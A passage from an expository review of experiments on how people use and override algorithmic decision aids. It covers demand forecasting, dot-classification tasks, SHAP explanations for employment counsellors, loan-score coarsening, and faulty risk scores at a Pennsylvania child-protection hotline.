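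The pattern of the errors may matter as much as their number or size. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes navigation experiments in which every wrong suggestion pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the right one. The researchers told participants this at the start, so anyone who recognised a wrong suggestion knew which way to go. Many participants learned to use the rule, though they didn't always understand when or why the agent was wrong. They had most trouble when a suggestion they knew was wrong pointed the way they already wanted to go. Similarly, when the agent correctly suggested a less direct path, participants could recognise that they should take it and still take the more direct one, hoping it would work. In the terms used earlier, that is an optimisation loss, because they chose wrongly despite having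 correct beliefs.

To correct an aid selectively, a user has to know both that it fails and when it fails. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), the aid fails in a predictable way over ten tasks, so the study can test separately whether people notice that its suggestions are inaccurate and whether they identify when. Participants also record a decision before they see the aid's and a final one afterwards, which shows whether someone with a wrong final answer started with it or got it from the aid.

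*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of error. Matzen and colleagues did vary the mix of false alarms and misses. With their most reliable aid, workers caught more errors overall when more of the aid's errors were false alarms. The researchers suggest that errors that are easy to spot keep people alert to the others. If so, removing only an aid's obvious errors could make its users worse at catching the rest.

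Who takes part may affect the results as much as the design does. Master workers beat other workers by 4 to 8 points on the same images, about as much as raising the aid's reliability from 70% to 90% improved performance. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random, and the instructions differed slightly, so the gap is only suggestive. Ambuehl and Thysen saw a similar difference. When they piloted their experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, more than 80% of participants never opened a chart. In the Zurich laboratory, where participants had to stay for at least 75 minutes and so gained little by rushing, 86% opened at least one in an average round.

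## Experiments in which the user knows something the model does not

A shop manager has a program that forecasts next week's sales from past sales and prices. She sees the same figures and also knows that a street festival will fill the town on Saturday. Because she has the one fact the model lacks, researchers can work out how she should use the forecast and measure how far real people in her position fall short of that.

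### Divide and conquer

Jones, Wheeler and colleagues (2006), in *Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice*, call the ideal strategy "divide-and-conquer". The manager relies entirely on the program to account for past sales and prices, which it already models. She puts all her effort into estimating how much the festival will change sales, and adjusts the forecast by that amount. If the program forecasts 100 sales and she expects the festival to add 40, she forecasts 140 without going back over past sales to check whether 100 was reasonable.

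The right adjustment is the program's average error when there is a festival, which may be less than the festival's whole effect. If the festival takes place every June, the sales data include earlier festivals, so the program's forecast may already account for 15 of the 40 extra sales. Adding the full 40 would then count those 15 twice.

Divide-and-conquer also depends on the program handling its own variables well, so it suits a model that omits a variable but not one with the wrong weights. If a traveller's app gives the weather three times the weight it should, he has to consider the weather again to correct the forecast, which this strategy rules out.

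In *The division of labor between human and computer*, Jones and Brown (2002) tested whether people leave the information a model covers to the model, think through the rest themselves, and adjust the model's advice accordingly. Participants who had the knowledge this strategy requires were no more likely to use it than those who lacked it. Some ignored the advice, and others spent their effort evaluating it. The experiment could have missed a small difference, but its result suggests that a paragraph in the manual would probably not be enough to get people to work this way.

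In the first of two later studies, Jones, Wheeler and colleagues found that people gave weight to the advice, the unmodelled information and the modelled information. Giving weight to the modelled information made their judgements worse, because the advice already reflected it and because people combine figures less consistently than a program does.

In the second study, judgements improved as people came closer to divide-and-conquer. Instruction combined with a feature of the decision aid moved them towards it. Given what Jones and Brown found about knowledge, the feature may have mattered more than the instruction.

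### Averaging with the algorithm

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people make their own prediction, look at the algorithm's, and settle on a point between the two. The weight they give to each stays the same from case to case, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice-weighting.

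Suppose the town holds an event in one week out of four, and each event adds 40 sales that the program's forecast leaves out. Leaving aside variation that nobody could predict, the program is exactly right in the other weeks. The manager's forecast includes the 40, but she predicts less accurately from past sales than the program does, so her forecast is typically off by 20 every week.

| How the manager forecasts | Typical error, event weeks | Typical error, other weeks | Typical error overall |
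|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the program's forecast | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Uses her own forecast | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Averages the two | 22 | 10 | 14 |
| Divides and conquers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an event week, averaging adds only 20 of the 40 sales it should, so the manager follows the program too closely. In an ordinary week, she has no extra information, but averaging still moves her halfway towards her own misreading of past sales, so she follows the program too little. No constant weight can solve both problems, and in this example none does better than one half.

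Averaging beats either forecast alone, which fits Blattberg and Hoch's finding that combining managers with models improved forecasts. It makes sense for someone who can't tell which weeks are unusual, but the manager can, and averaging doesn't use that knowledge. Divide-and-conquer would do as well as averaging even if her estimate of an event's effect were typically off by 28 sales.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their account online by asking participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. Participants showed the expected bias, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

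In a second experiment, the researchers told users what information the algorithm takes into account, but not how it works. This feature transparency helped users judge when and how to depart from the algorithm, and it reduced prediction error by 25%. The manager, for example, would be told that the program uses past sales and prices, and could work out for herself that it doesn't account for the festival.

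A third experiment tested an intervention meant to stop people from averaging and get them to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. The intervention reduced error by 34%. Completely removing a habit that raises error by 61% would cut error by 38%, and removing one that raises it by 20% would cut error by 17%. The three experiments may not share a baseline, but the effects of both interventions look large enough to have removed much of the harm.

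A company can also ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what only they know, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this method and proves that it gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The manager's complete forecast mixes her knowledge of the event with her misreading of past sales, and the program can't fully separate the two. Asking only about the event keeps the misreading out of the forecast.

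A manager who made no random errors would lose nothing by giving a complete forecast, because the program could subtract its own figure from hers and recover the 40 exactly. But if the program mishandles past sales, the narrower question leaves her no way to correct it.

### What the ideal combination could achieve

Sometimes a person's private information is only their own observation of the case. For example, a radiologist and a program may examine the same patient with different tests, neither of which is conclusive. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people distinguish two possibilities from uncertain evidence, gives the best result they could reach together.

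Suppose an observer has to decide whether an image is mostly orange or mostly blue. Orange images look more orange on average, but impressions vary enough that some blue images look more orange than some orange ones. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of orange and blue images, measured in standard deviations. Someone who is guessing has a *d*′ of 0. Someone who favours neither colour is right with probability Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An aid that is right 93% of the time therefore has a *d*′ of about 2.95, while a person with a *d*′ of 1.5 is right 77% of the time.

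If the aid reports the strength of its evidence and its errors are independent of the person's, the best strategy is to weight each source's evidence by its *d*′ and add the two. The averages for orange and blue images are then *d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>² apart, and the standard deviation is the square root of the same sum. Dividing one by the other gives

*d*′<sub>best</sub> = √(*d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>²) = √(2.95² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.31,

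or 95% correct. A person who is much less accurate than the aid could still remove almost a third of its errors.

Most of that gain depends on knowing how strong the aid's evidence is. If the aid shows only "orange" or "blue", the person should contradict it only when her own evidence favours the other colour by more than 93 to 7. That happens on roughly 2% of images, and contradicting the aid on those images raises accuracy from 93% to just 93.5%.

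The gain also depends on how independent the errors are. If the random errors in the two sources have a correlation of about 0.5, the best combination is no better than the aid alone. A person who still weighted the sources as if their errors were independent would fall to 92% correct, and would do better to comply with the aid. Amin and colleagues analyse this error, called correlation neglect, which occurs here in a choice between two options.

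### A 93% reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested how close people come to the ideal in three experiments with a total of 113 participants at Flinders University in Australia. Participants sorted images of random orange and blue dots. Each dot had a 52% chance of being orange in an orange image and a 48% chance in a blue image. After practice, each person classified 100 images alone and 100 with an aid whose *d*′ was 3.

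The aid gave its answer a second before each image appeared. In the first and third experiments, it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer had been right.

This aid was correctly specified. The computer generated its evidence by adding random noise to the correct answer, so its errors were independent of the participant's and had no pattern to learn. Any shortfall from the ideal therefore came from how people combined the aid's answer with what they saw, and the experiments measure only strategy-limited loss.

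Participants were right on about 84% of images without the aid and 90% with it. They would have scored 93% by always pressing the button the aid named, so their compensation was about −3 points. The best use of the graded aid would have left errors on about 3% of images, so roughly 7 of the 10 points of error with the aid were strategy-limited.

Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' sensitivity with the predictions of seven strategies and report the gap for each strategy, averaged over all three experiments. The table converts those gaps into approximate values of *d*′, using the aid's *d*′ of 3 as the reference point.

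| Strategy | Approximate *d*′ |
|---|---|
| Weight both sources of evidence by their sensitivity | 3.7 |
| Weight both sources of evidence equally | 3.6 |
| Require the ideal amount of extra evidence before contradicting the aid | 3.4 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 3.2 |
| Leave every decision to the more accurate of the two | 3.0 |
| Follow the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | 2.8 |
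| *Participants with the aid* | *2.7* |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | 2.4 |
| *Participants alone* | *2.2* |

Participants did worse than five of the seven strategies, including simply deferring to whichever was more accurate, the person or the aid. Their sensitivity came closest to that of someone who follows the aid in a random 93% of disagreements because it is right 93% of the time. This strategy, called probability matching, is the same mistake as switching routes on 4% of trips because 4% of them have a hidden conflict. Settling disagreements at random can only produce an accuracy between the person's and the aid's.

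The numerical ratings made no detectable difference to how much the aid helped. The aid raised *d*′ by 0.48 in the first experiment, which had ratings, and by 0.55 in the second, which didn't. In the third experiment, participants had ratings and also gained or lost five points for each answer, and the aid raised *d*′ by 0.58. The intervals around these comparisons are wide enough that either the ratings or the points could have had a modest effect.

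Using the ratings ideally would have been hard, because participants would have had to know how reliable their own impressions were and what a rating of 2.14 implied. But weighting the ratings and their own impressions equally would have worked almost as well as using the best weights. Even more simply, they could have followed the aid in a disagreement only when its rating was high. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have ignored the ratings to save effort.

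### Which strategy were they using?

A strategy can predict how well people do even if they don't use it. If participants had been matching probabilities, their answers would have leaned much more towards the aid's. None of the seven strategies reproduced both participants' sensitivity and how far their answers leaned towards the aid's.

Bartlett and McCarley then fitted more flexible versions, two of which matched the data about equally well. In one, people require extra evidence before contradicting the aid, but they shift their standard only about half as far as they should. In the other, each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

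The two accounts call for different remedies. If the half-sized shift is right, people already override the aid mainly when they are confident, and they need to give its advice more weight. If the fixed share is right, they override it regardless of their confidence, and they would first have to learn which disagreements to decide for themselves. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the half-sized shift, partly because it implies a consistent tendency across people. They propose checking whether people override the aid more often when the evidence in the image is strong.

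### Inferring reliance without an unaided answer

A researcher can easily see whether people follow advice if they answer once before seeing it and again afterwards. But many real aids show their advice from the start. If a doctor sees a program's diagnosis first and gives the same one, she may have followed the program or reached the same conclusion herself.

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI‑Assisted Decision‑making*, estimate what people would have answered without the aid. Their participants identified objects in distorted pictures, choosing from 16 categories. They alternated between 48 pictures with AI advice on the screen and 16 without it. Some participants saw a given picture with advice and others saw it without, but nobody saw it both ways.

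The method starts by fitting an item-response model, a statistical tool best known from exam scoring, to the unaided answers. The model estimates each person's ability and each picture's difficulty, which together give *θ*, the probability that the person would identify the picture correctly alone.

The method then assumes that people keep any answer the AI agrees with, and that in a disagreement they switch to the AI's answer with probability *α*. So

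- if the AI is right, the person is right with probability *θ* + (1 − *θ*)*α*;
- if the AI is wrong, the person is right with probability *θ*(1 − *α*).

Suppose people identify a picture correctly 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time when they see correct advice. Then 0.8 = 0.6 + 0.4*α*, so *α* is one half. Their final answers match the correct advice four times out of five, but they take the advice in only half of the cases where they would have disagreed with it. With the same *α*, wrong advice would reduce their accuracy from 60% to 30%.

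Tejeda and colleagues let *α* vary with the person's confidence and with the AI's confidence and accuracy. When advice is on the screen, they also have to infer the person's unaided confidence from how that person's confidence relates to accuracy on other pictures.

The method's weak point is its assumption that people examine a picture just as carefully when the advice is already there. In Matzen and colleagues' letter search, people seemed to search less well when an aid had drawn boxes. If that happened here, *θ* would be too high for the aided pictures, and the method could wrongly count some of the lost effort as switching.

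Tejeda and colleagues checked the method with a second experiment, in which people answered before and after seeing the advice. The first experiment had 60 participants and the second had 75, all recruited online. In both, people took advice more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate. Accuracy was also similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% with the three AIs when the advice appeared at once, and 56%, 61% and 65% when it came after a first answer. The estimated and observed rates of switching differed somewhat, so the check supports the general patterns the method finds more than its exact values.

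### Were these users any better?

Tejeda and colleagues conclude that participants relied on the AI very effectively. The average participant's policy beat 97% of randomly generated policies with the least accurate AI, 87% with the middle one and 92% with the most accurate. But many random policies are absurd, such as taking advice when the person is certain and the AI is unsure, and refusing it when the reverse is true. Beating most of them doesn't show that a policy is close to the best possible.

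Comparing participants with plain compliance is a more demanding test. The least accurate AI was worse than people working alone. Participants who used it did better than they did unaided, and therefore better than the AI, so their compensation was positive. With the other two AIs, they did about as well as the AI alone, so their compensation was close to zero, which is still better than the negative figure in the dot experiments.

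The participants in the picture experiments took account of both their own confidence and the AI's, while Bartlett and McCarley's participants seem to have ignored the aid's ratings. Feedback can't explain the difference, because both groups received it after every answer. Tejeda and colleagues point out that most people are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they have a good sense of when they are unsure. But few people have experience judging whether 52% of the dots in an image are orange.

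The displays also differed. In the picture task, categories to which the AI gave a higher probability were shaded darker, and participants could see at a glance that a prediction was uncertain when several categories were pale. In the dot task, participants saw a single number on an unfamiliar scale and had to remember it while they looked at the image.

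## Experiments with explanations, feedback and limits on overriding

Designers who can't correct an aid's model can still change what its users see, what they learn from their mistakes and when they may override it. A limit on overriding gives users no new information, so it can reduce only the strategy-limited part of the loss, and it may block useful corrections. Suppose the designers in the route example lock every driver into the app's route. Everyone then loses 1.0 minute a trip, which is 0.23 minutes less than before for the driver who acted on half the radio reports and also switched at random, but 0.30 minutes more for the driver who acted on half the reports and otherwise followed the app.

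Feedback and explanations can teach users how the model errs, which reduces the part of the strategy-limited loss that comes from ignorance. An explanation can also reduce the model-limited loss if it includes information about the case that users couldn't see for themselves.

### Feedback on how people weigh the cues

*How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations* (Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues, 2009) tested whether feedback could bring people's view of a task closer to the model inside a decision support system (DSS). Participants played a charity's marketing manager and decided which of 200,000 fictional past donors to ask for money. An earlier working paper, *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems* (Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed results for 72 of 81 MBA students. The other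 nine were excluded because their first ratings followed no consistent pattern. The published figures may differ, because a summary of the published study, ESSEC Knowledge's *Using Feedback to Build Trust*, also mentions practising charity managers among the participants.

Each student rated 20 donors from 0 to 100, knowing each donor's age and how recently, how often and how generously they had given. The researchers used a regression to infer how much weight each student gave each fact, as in a lens study. The aid then predicted how much a campaign based on those weights would raise. Students did this ten times with the same donors.

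The control group saw only the predicted revenue. A second group also saw the most a campaign could raise, which Kayande and colleagues call upside potential. A third group instead got corrective feedback on which facts they were weighting too heavily, too lightly or in the wrong direction. The fourth group got both.

The students then rated the same donors once more for a campaign that affected their pay, and then rated 20 new donors without the aid. The researchers measured lasting learning by how much closer a student's weights were to the true weights in this last round than in the first.

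| Feedback besides predicted revenue | Movement towards the true weights | Campaign result, same donors | Campaign result, new donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | $76,328 | $61,583 |
| Upside potential | 5.3 | $77,860 | $62,301 |
| Corrective feedback | 5.4 | $84,226 | $62,778 |
| Both | 12.5 | $85,118 | $76,402 |

The best possible result in each campaign was about $100,000. Corrective feedback alone helped students with the donors they had practised on, but most of the gain disappeared with new donors. With new donors, students who got both kinds of feedback earned $14,800 more than the control group, which removed about two-fifths of the shortfall.

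Kayande and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback produce little lasting learning unless people get both, because one motivates them to change and the other shows them in which direction. The campaign results for new donors fit this conclusion well, but the students' weights fit it less well. Each kind alone moved the weights about 5 points further than in the control group, and both together moved them about 12 points further, which is not much more than the sum of the two separate effects. With only 16 to 20 students in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

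The aid in this experiment contained the true model, so the whole shortfall was strategy-limited, and learning to apply the aid's model could only help students. The same feedback from a misspecified aid could do harm. If the aid's model had left out age, which had the second-largest true weight, a student who weighted age correctly would have read that she was overestimating its importance. The figure for upside potential would also have been wrong, because it came from the same model.

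Students whose weights moved closer to the aid's also rated the aid better. If the model is wrong, this kind of feedback might therefore teach people its error and make them like the aid more. To help users compensate, feedback has to come from real outcomes or from someone who knows the model's faults.

### What an explanation can reveal

SHAP, a common explanation method, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. It starts from the average and adds the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction. Because the change can depend on which features have already been added, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

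The flight app gives the weather three times its proper weight. On a day when congestion adds 4 minutes to the average delay and the weather adds 2, the app forecasts 10 extra minutes. SHAP attributes 4 of them to congestion and 6 to the weather. A traveller who knows about the wrong weight can divide the 6 by three and reach the correct total of 6 minutes, even if he can't see the weather. Without the explanation, his best correction would leave a typical error of 3.2 minutes, so here the explanation removes a model-limited loss.

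If the app leaves the weather out, SHAP attributes 4 minutes to congestion and can't supply the missing 2. The explanation may still reveal the omission if the screen lists every variable in the model, because a traveller who knows that weather matters can notice it isn't there and look out of the window. If the screen lists only the largest contributions, he can't tell whether the weather is missing from the model or just contributes little today. With either screen, he has to think of the weather himself, because the list doesn't mention it.

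Even with a complete list, he may not know how much to correct, because another variable, such as the month, may already account for part of the weather's effect.

### Explanations for employment counsellors

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) tested SHAP in a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors judged whether each newly registered person was likely to be out of work for a year or more. A machine-learning model gave them a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, and they could replace the rating with their own. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the score and the rating. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important.

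The model tended to treat a college education as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. Wan and colleagues examined what happened when the explanation showed this disagreement. They analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk and compared the final ratings with the candidates' outcomes by December 2021.

Counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors without them when a college education was not among the six features. When it was, they were about 14 points less accurate than counsellors without explanations on cases where an explanation would have included it.

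Most of the additional harm came from overrides. For candidates whose explanation would have included a college education, the control group's overridden ratings were about 16 points less accurate than the ratings they kept. With explanations, the gap was about 28 points. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that the disputed feature drew attention away from the rest of the case, but they didn't measure attention.

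The researchers randomised job centres, not individual counsellors, and don't mention correcting their statistics for this. There are only 20 ways to pick three centres out of six, so a difference between centres could account for some of the overall effect. The contrast between cases where the explanation mentioned a college education and cases where it didn't is more convincing, because both kinds of case occurred in every centre.

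The experiment measures total accuracy and doesn't separate the two losses. Counsellors usually met candidates in person and may have learned things the model didn't use, but nobody calculated how well they could have done with that information. The regressions give some evidence that many overrides were harmful. For the other high-risk candidates, the control group's final ratings were 43 percentage points less accurate when counsellors overrode the model than when they kept its rating. Unless counsellors were right about more than 93% of the ratings they kept, most of those overrides replaced a correct rating with a wrong one.

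Wan and colleagues used an ordinary trained model, so they didn't know in advance which of its weights were wrong. *Model Blindness II*, which added an explanation to its route recommender, avoids that problem.

### Explanations, trust and understanding

Explanations can also change how much people trust an aid. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices online with advice from an AI, and varied whether the advice came with an explanation of how features affected it. They counted "positive consultations", in which someone replaces a wrong first answer with the AI's correct one, and "negative consultations", in which someone replaces a correct first answer with the AI's wrong one.

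The explanations had competing effects on harmful switches. People who found the AI more transparent made fewer of them, other things being equal. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with more frequent harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on helpful switches.

Opposing effects can cancel out, so this pattern doesn't show by itself that explanations made decisions worse overall. The researchers randomised the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, so people who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways that made them follow it.

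A negative consultation is a missed chance to compensate, since the user had the right answer and gave it up. Counting these switches is more informative about compensation than total accuracy is. The count still doesn't measure the strategy-limited loss, because some correct first answers are lucky guesses that a careful person would have been right to abandon.

To correct an aid in new cases, users need some idea of how its model works, and explanations may not give them one. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, and another got a score for each feature's importance. The other two got counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a different price. One of these groups saw a single value for each feature,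 and the other saw a range, such as any floor area between 110 and 130 square metres.

When the AI's prediction was on the screen, only people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. Their advantage over the other explanation groups was not significant. The researchers then removed the AI's prediction and asked participants what it would be. No group did significantly better than the others, so the explanations had helped people price individual houses without teaching them to anticipate the model.

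In the last part, participants chose whether to use their own estimate or the AI's. People who had seen ranges chose the AI more often when they had all ten facts about the house. When the researchers hid three of the facts from participants, the groups no longer differed. Here the user lacked information that the model had, which is the reverse of an omitted variable. Röber and colleagues report errors and reliance, but they don't estimate how well people could have done with the information they saw.

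### Restricting and guiding adjustments

*Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested limits on overriding an aid that had a known omission. 130 students forecast a product's monthly sales for 41 months, starting each time from a statistical forecast that ignored sales promotions. In the nine months with a promotion, a message board announced it and gave the estimated effects of similar promotions. In seven other months, the board carried rumours, such as a sales manager's gut feeling, which were a poor guide to sales.

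A control group could adjust the forecast freely. In the restricted group, the program rejected small adjustments, because earlier research had found that these usually waste effort or do harm. The smallest adjustment allowed was a little over 31 or 51 units, depending on how noisy the sales were. In the guided group, people who tried to adjust the forecast in a month without a promotion saw a warning that this would probably reduce accuracy. If they left the forecast alone in a promotion month, they saw advice to consider changing it. They could ignore either message.

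The table gives the average percentage error, measured against underlying demand without its random noise.

| Months | Statistical forecast alone | Free to adjust | Small adjustments banned | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (25) | 19.6 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 22.8 |
| Rumour (7) | 22.4 | 26.3 | 33.5 | 25.4 |
| Promotion (9) | 30.2 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 23.5 |
| All (41) | 22.4 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 23.4 |

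The first column is the error from plain compliance. Students who could adjust freely cut that error by 7.5 points in promotion months but added 3 to 4 points in the other months. Because the other months were more common, the students' compensation over the whole experiment was −1 point, a net increase in error.

The ban on small adjustments made things worse. Students in the restricted group made fewer adjustments in ordinary months, but larger ones. When the program rejected an adjustment in a rumour month, they entered a larger one two-thirds of the time, and nearly four-fifths of these larger adjustments reduced accuracy. The ban also led them to adjust less often in promotion months, when adjustments were needed.

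Students mostly ignored the guidance. In months without a promotion, they went ahead with more than three-quarters of the adjustments that triggered a warning. In promotion months, they followed the advice to adjust about half the time. The guided group had lower errors against actual sales than the control group (22.4% compared with 25.1%), but Goodwin and colleagues based their statistical tests on underlying demand. Jones, Wheeler and colleagues had more success when they combined instruction with a feature of the aid.

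Limiting when people can adjust the forecast might work better than limiting the size of their adjustments. If the control group had adjusted only in promotion months, with the same accuracy in those months, their average error would have been 20.8%, lower than the statistical forecast's 22.4%. But the designers would have to know what the model leaves out. A manager who learned of a strike at a rival's factory in a month without a promotion could not adjust the forecast for it.

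Goodwin and colleagues' design comes close to separating the two losses. The promotion months show how well people correct for the omission, and the other months show the errors they add themselves. But it lacks an estimate of the best forecast a student could have made from the message board, so it can't show how much of the remaining error in promotion months was avoidable.

### Showing loan specialists less

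Designers can also change the output itself. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing an AI's exact score with a label that shows only whether the score is above or below a threshold. The label is a garbling of the score in Blackwell's sense, so it can't improve the best result people could achieve with the aid. Any benefit must come from reducing the strategy-limited loss.

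Suppose a loan specialist should approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but she distrusts the AI and requires a score of 60%. She wrongly rejects an applicant who scores 55%. If the screen shows only "above 50%", she can't tell that applicant from one who scores 90%. Most people in the combined group repay, so she approves them all.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. They randomly assigned the specialists to see no AI score, the exact score, or a label with a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Their theory predicted that 50% would work best, because someone relying on the AI alone should switch from rejecting to approving at that point.

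Specialists with the 50% label were 4 percentage points more accurate than those with the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the exact score. The 50% label also beat the other two labels, so a simpler display doesn't explain the whole benefit. A statistical model predicts that choosing the threshold for each person would add another 2.5 points, but this is not an experimental result.

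This experiment isolates the strategy-limited loss. Once the AI's score was known, the specialists' own reading of an application did not help predict repayment, so the best strategy was to follow the 50% threshold every time. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between specialists who saw the exact score and an ideal decision-maker, which implies a gap of about 10 points. Even with the best label, specialists were about 6 points less accurate than if they had always followed the threshold.

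Coarsening is riskier when users have information the model lacks, like the traveller who sees a storm but whose app shows only "late" or "on time". Suppose a loan specialist learns that an applicant has just found a better job, which doubles the odds of repayment. She should approve the loan if the model's score was 45%, since the chance of repayment is now 62%, but not if the score was 10%, since the chance is now only 18%. If she sees only the label "below 50%", she can't tell which case she has.

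## Evidence from decision aids in daily use

Employers often record what a decision aid recommended and what their staff did, but seldom what a sound aid would have recommended in the same case. Without that information, it's hard to tell whether staff who overrode the aid corrected a mistake or made one. A computer fault at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania allowed that comparison.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

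In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its hotline workers a risk score to help them decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. The tool uses the county's records on the people involved to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove each child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. It converts both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

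The county later discovered that many scores were wrong. Some database queries had returned zeros by mistake, so the tool treated some people with a history of contact with the authorities as if they had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what the workers did with these scores. The same researchers then wrote a fuller analysis under the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), which adds regressions and is more cautious on one point. The two papers use different samples. Workers investigated about 45% of cases in the first, and 63% before the tool arrived and 57% afterwards in the second.

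Deliberately showing wrong scores to people deciding about real children would be unethical. The fault did this by accident, and the researchers could later recalculate each score from corrected inputs. For every call, they had the score the worker saw and a close estimate of the one she should have seen. The estimate isn't exact because records, such as who is named as the suspected abuser, may change as a case develops.

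The displayed score was too low on 53% of the 10,946 calls in the later paper, too high on 24% and exactly right on 22%, though most errors were small. More seriously, 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had a flag didn't get one.

Fogliato and colleagues call an override corrective if the worker departs from a score that was wrong. For example, a worker sees a 12 and no flag but sends the call for investigation, and the recalculated score is 19. Workers did not follow the display blindly. If they had, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the correct score was. In the 2020 paper, among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. When investigators followed up these calls, they opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15%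 of the second.

The missing flags made little difference either. Workers investigated about 77% of the calls that deserved a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. Most of the calls missing a flag still displayed a fairly high score, so workers could often investigate them without going against the score. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were just as likely to investigate when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, which is hard to explain as compliance with the score.

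In the regressions, among calls with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score had been too low as when it had been right. A worker who knew the correct score would have treated the two groups alike. The likely explanation is that the fault mostly affected families with a history, since a query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no record, and that these families may have been at greater risk than even the correct score suggested. Later findings fit this explanation. Among calls sent for investigation, the odds that the family received services or that the county reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high when the displayed score had been too low.

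So the study can show that workers didn't follow the display blindly, but it can't measure precisely how much they corrected. A cleaner test would check whether workers already favoured the same kinds of call before the tool arrived, but nobody could reproduce the fault, so the researchers couldn't work out which earlier calls it would have affected. The workers could have compensated without noticing anything wrong with the scores, by reading the files and listening to the callers as they always had.

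Workers may have done worse when the tool flagged a call by mistake. In the later paper, a mistaken flag was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation, and these investigations seemed less likely than similar ones to lead to services. But only 41 calls had a mistaken flag, and neither result met the researchers' standard of significance. The 2020 paper expressed more confidence that workers recognised mistaken flags, because they investigated 57% of those calls compared with 66% of all flagged calls. With about 40 calls, a nine-point gap could easily be chance. Dismissing a flagged call also required a supervisor's approval, so a worker who recognised the error might still have decided it wasn't worth arguing.

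A model's structure may be sound even when its inputs are faulty, so a score computed from faulty inputs isn't strictly a case of misspecification. For the worker, though, a tool that reads a parent's record as blank is much like a model that leaves the record out, and she can correct both by looking it up. An omitted variable should be easier to learn about than this fault, because it is missing every time, while the fault varied from call to call. On the other hand, these workers had the missing facts in another system, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they can't answer that from their data.

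### Judging a decision by outcomes nobody saw

The hotline's records contain investigators' findings only for the calls that workers sent to them. Of every 100 calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15 that weren't lower than they should have been, workers sent about 30 for investigation, and four or five of those led to a case. The records can't show how many of the other 70 would have led to a case if investigated. Without that number, a researcher can't work out the loss from the workers' decisions or from always following the score.

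A bail judge's records show whether a defendant misbehaved only if the judge released him. Researchers can work around this problem where courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 70% see misconduct by 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see misconduct by 18%. Because the judges have similar defendants, a researcher can extend the line through these two points to a release rate of 100%, which gives an estimated misconduct rate of 20% for the whole group. The researcher can repeat this for different cutoffs on the score, then compare each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants by score alone. The estimate assumes that the trend continues beyond the observed release rates, so it is safest when some judges already release nearly everyone.

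*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges often override algorithms' recommendations. It also describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The review suggests that these judges may be better at picking out the relevant facts from whatever else they know. With so few judges, this is only suggestive, but it's a reason not to evaluate overrides by a court's average, which could hide a few judges who compensate well among many who don't.

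### A tool that ignores the current report

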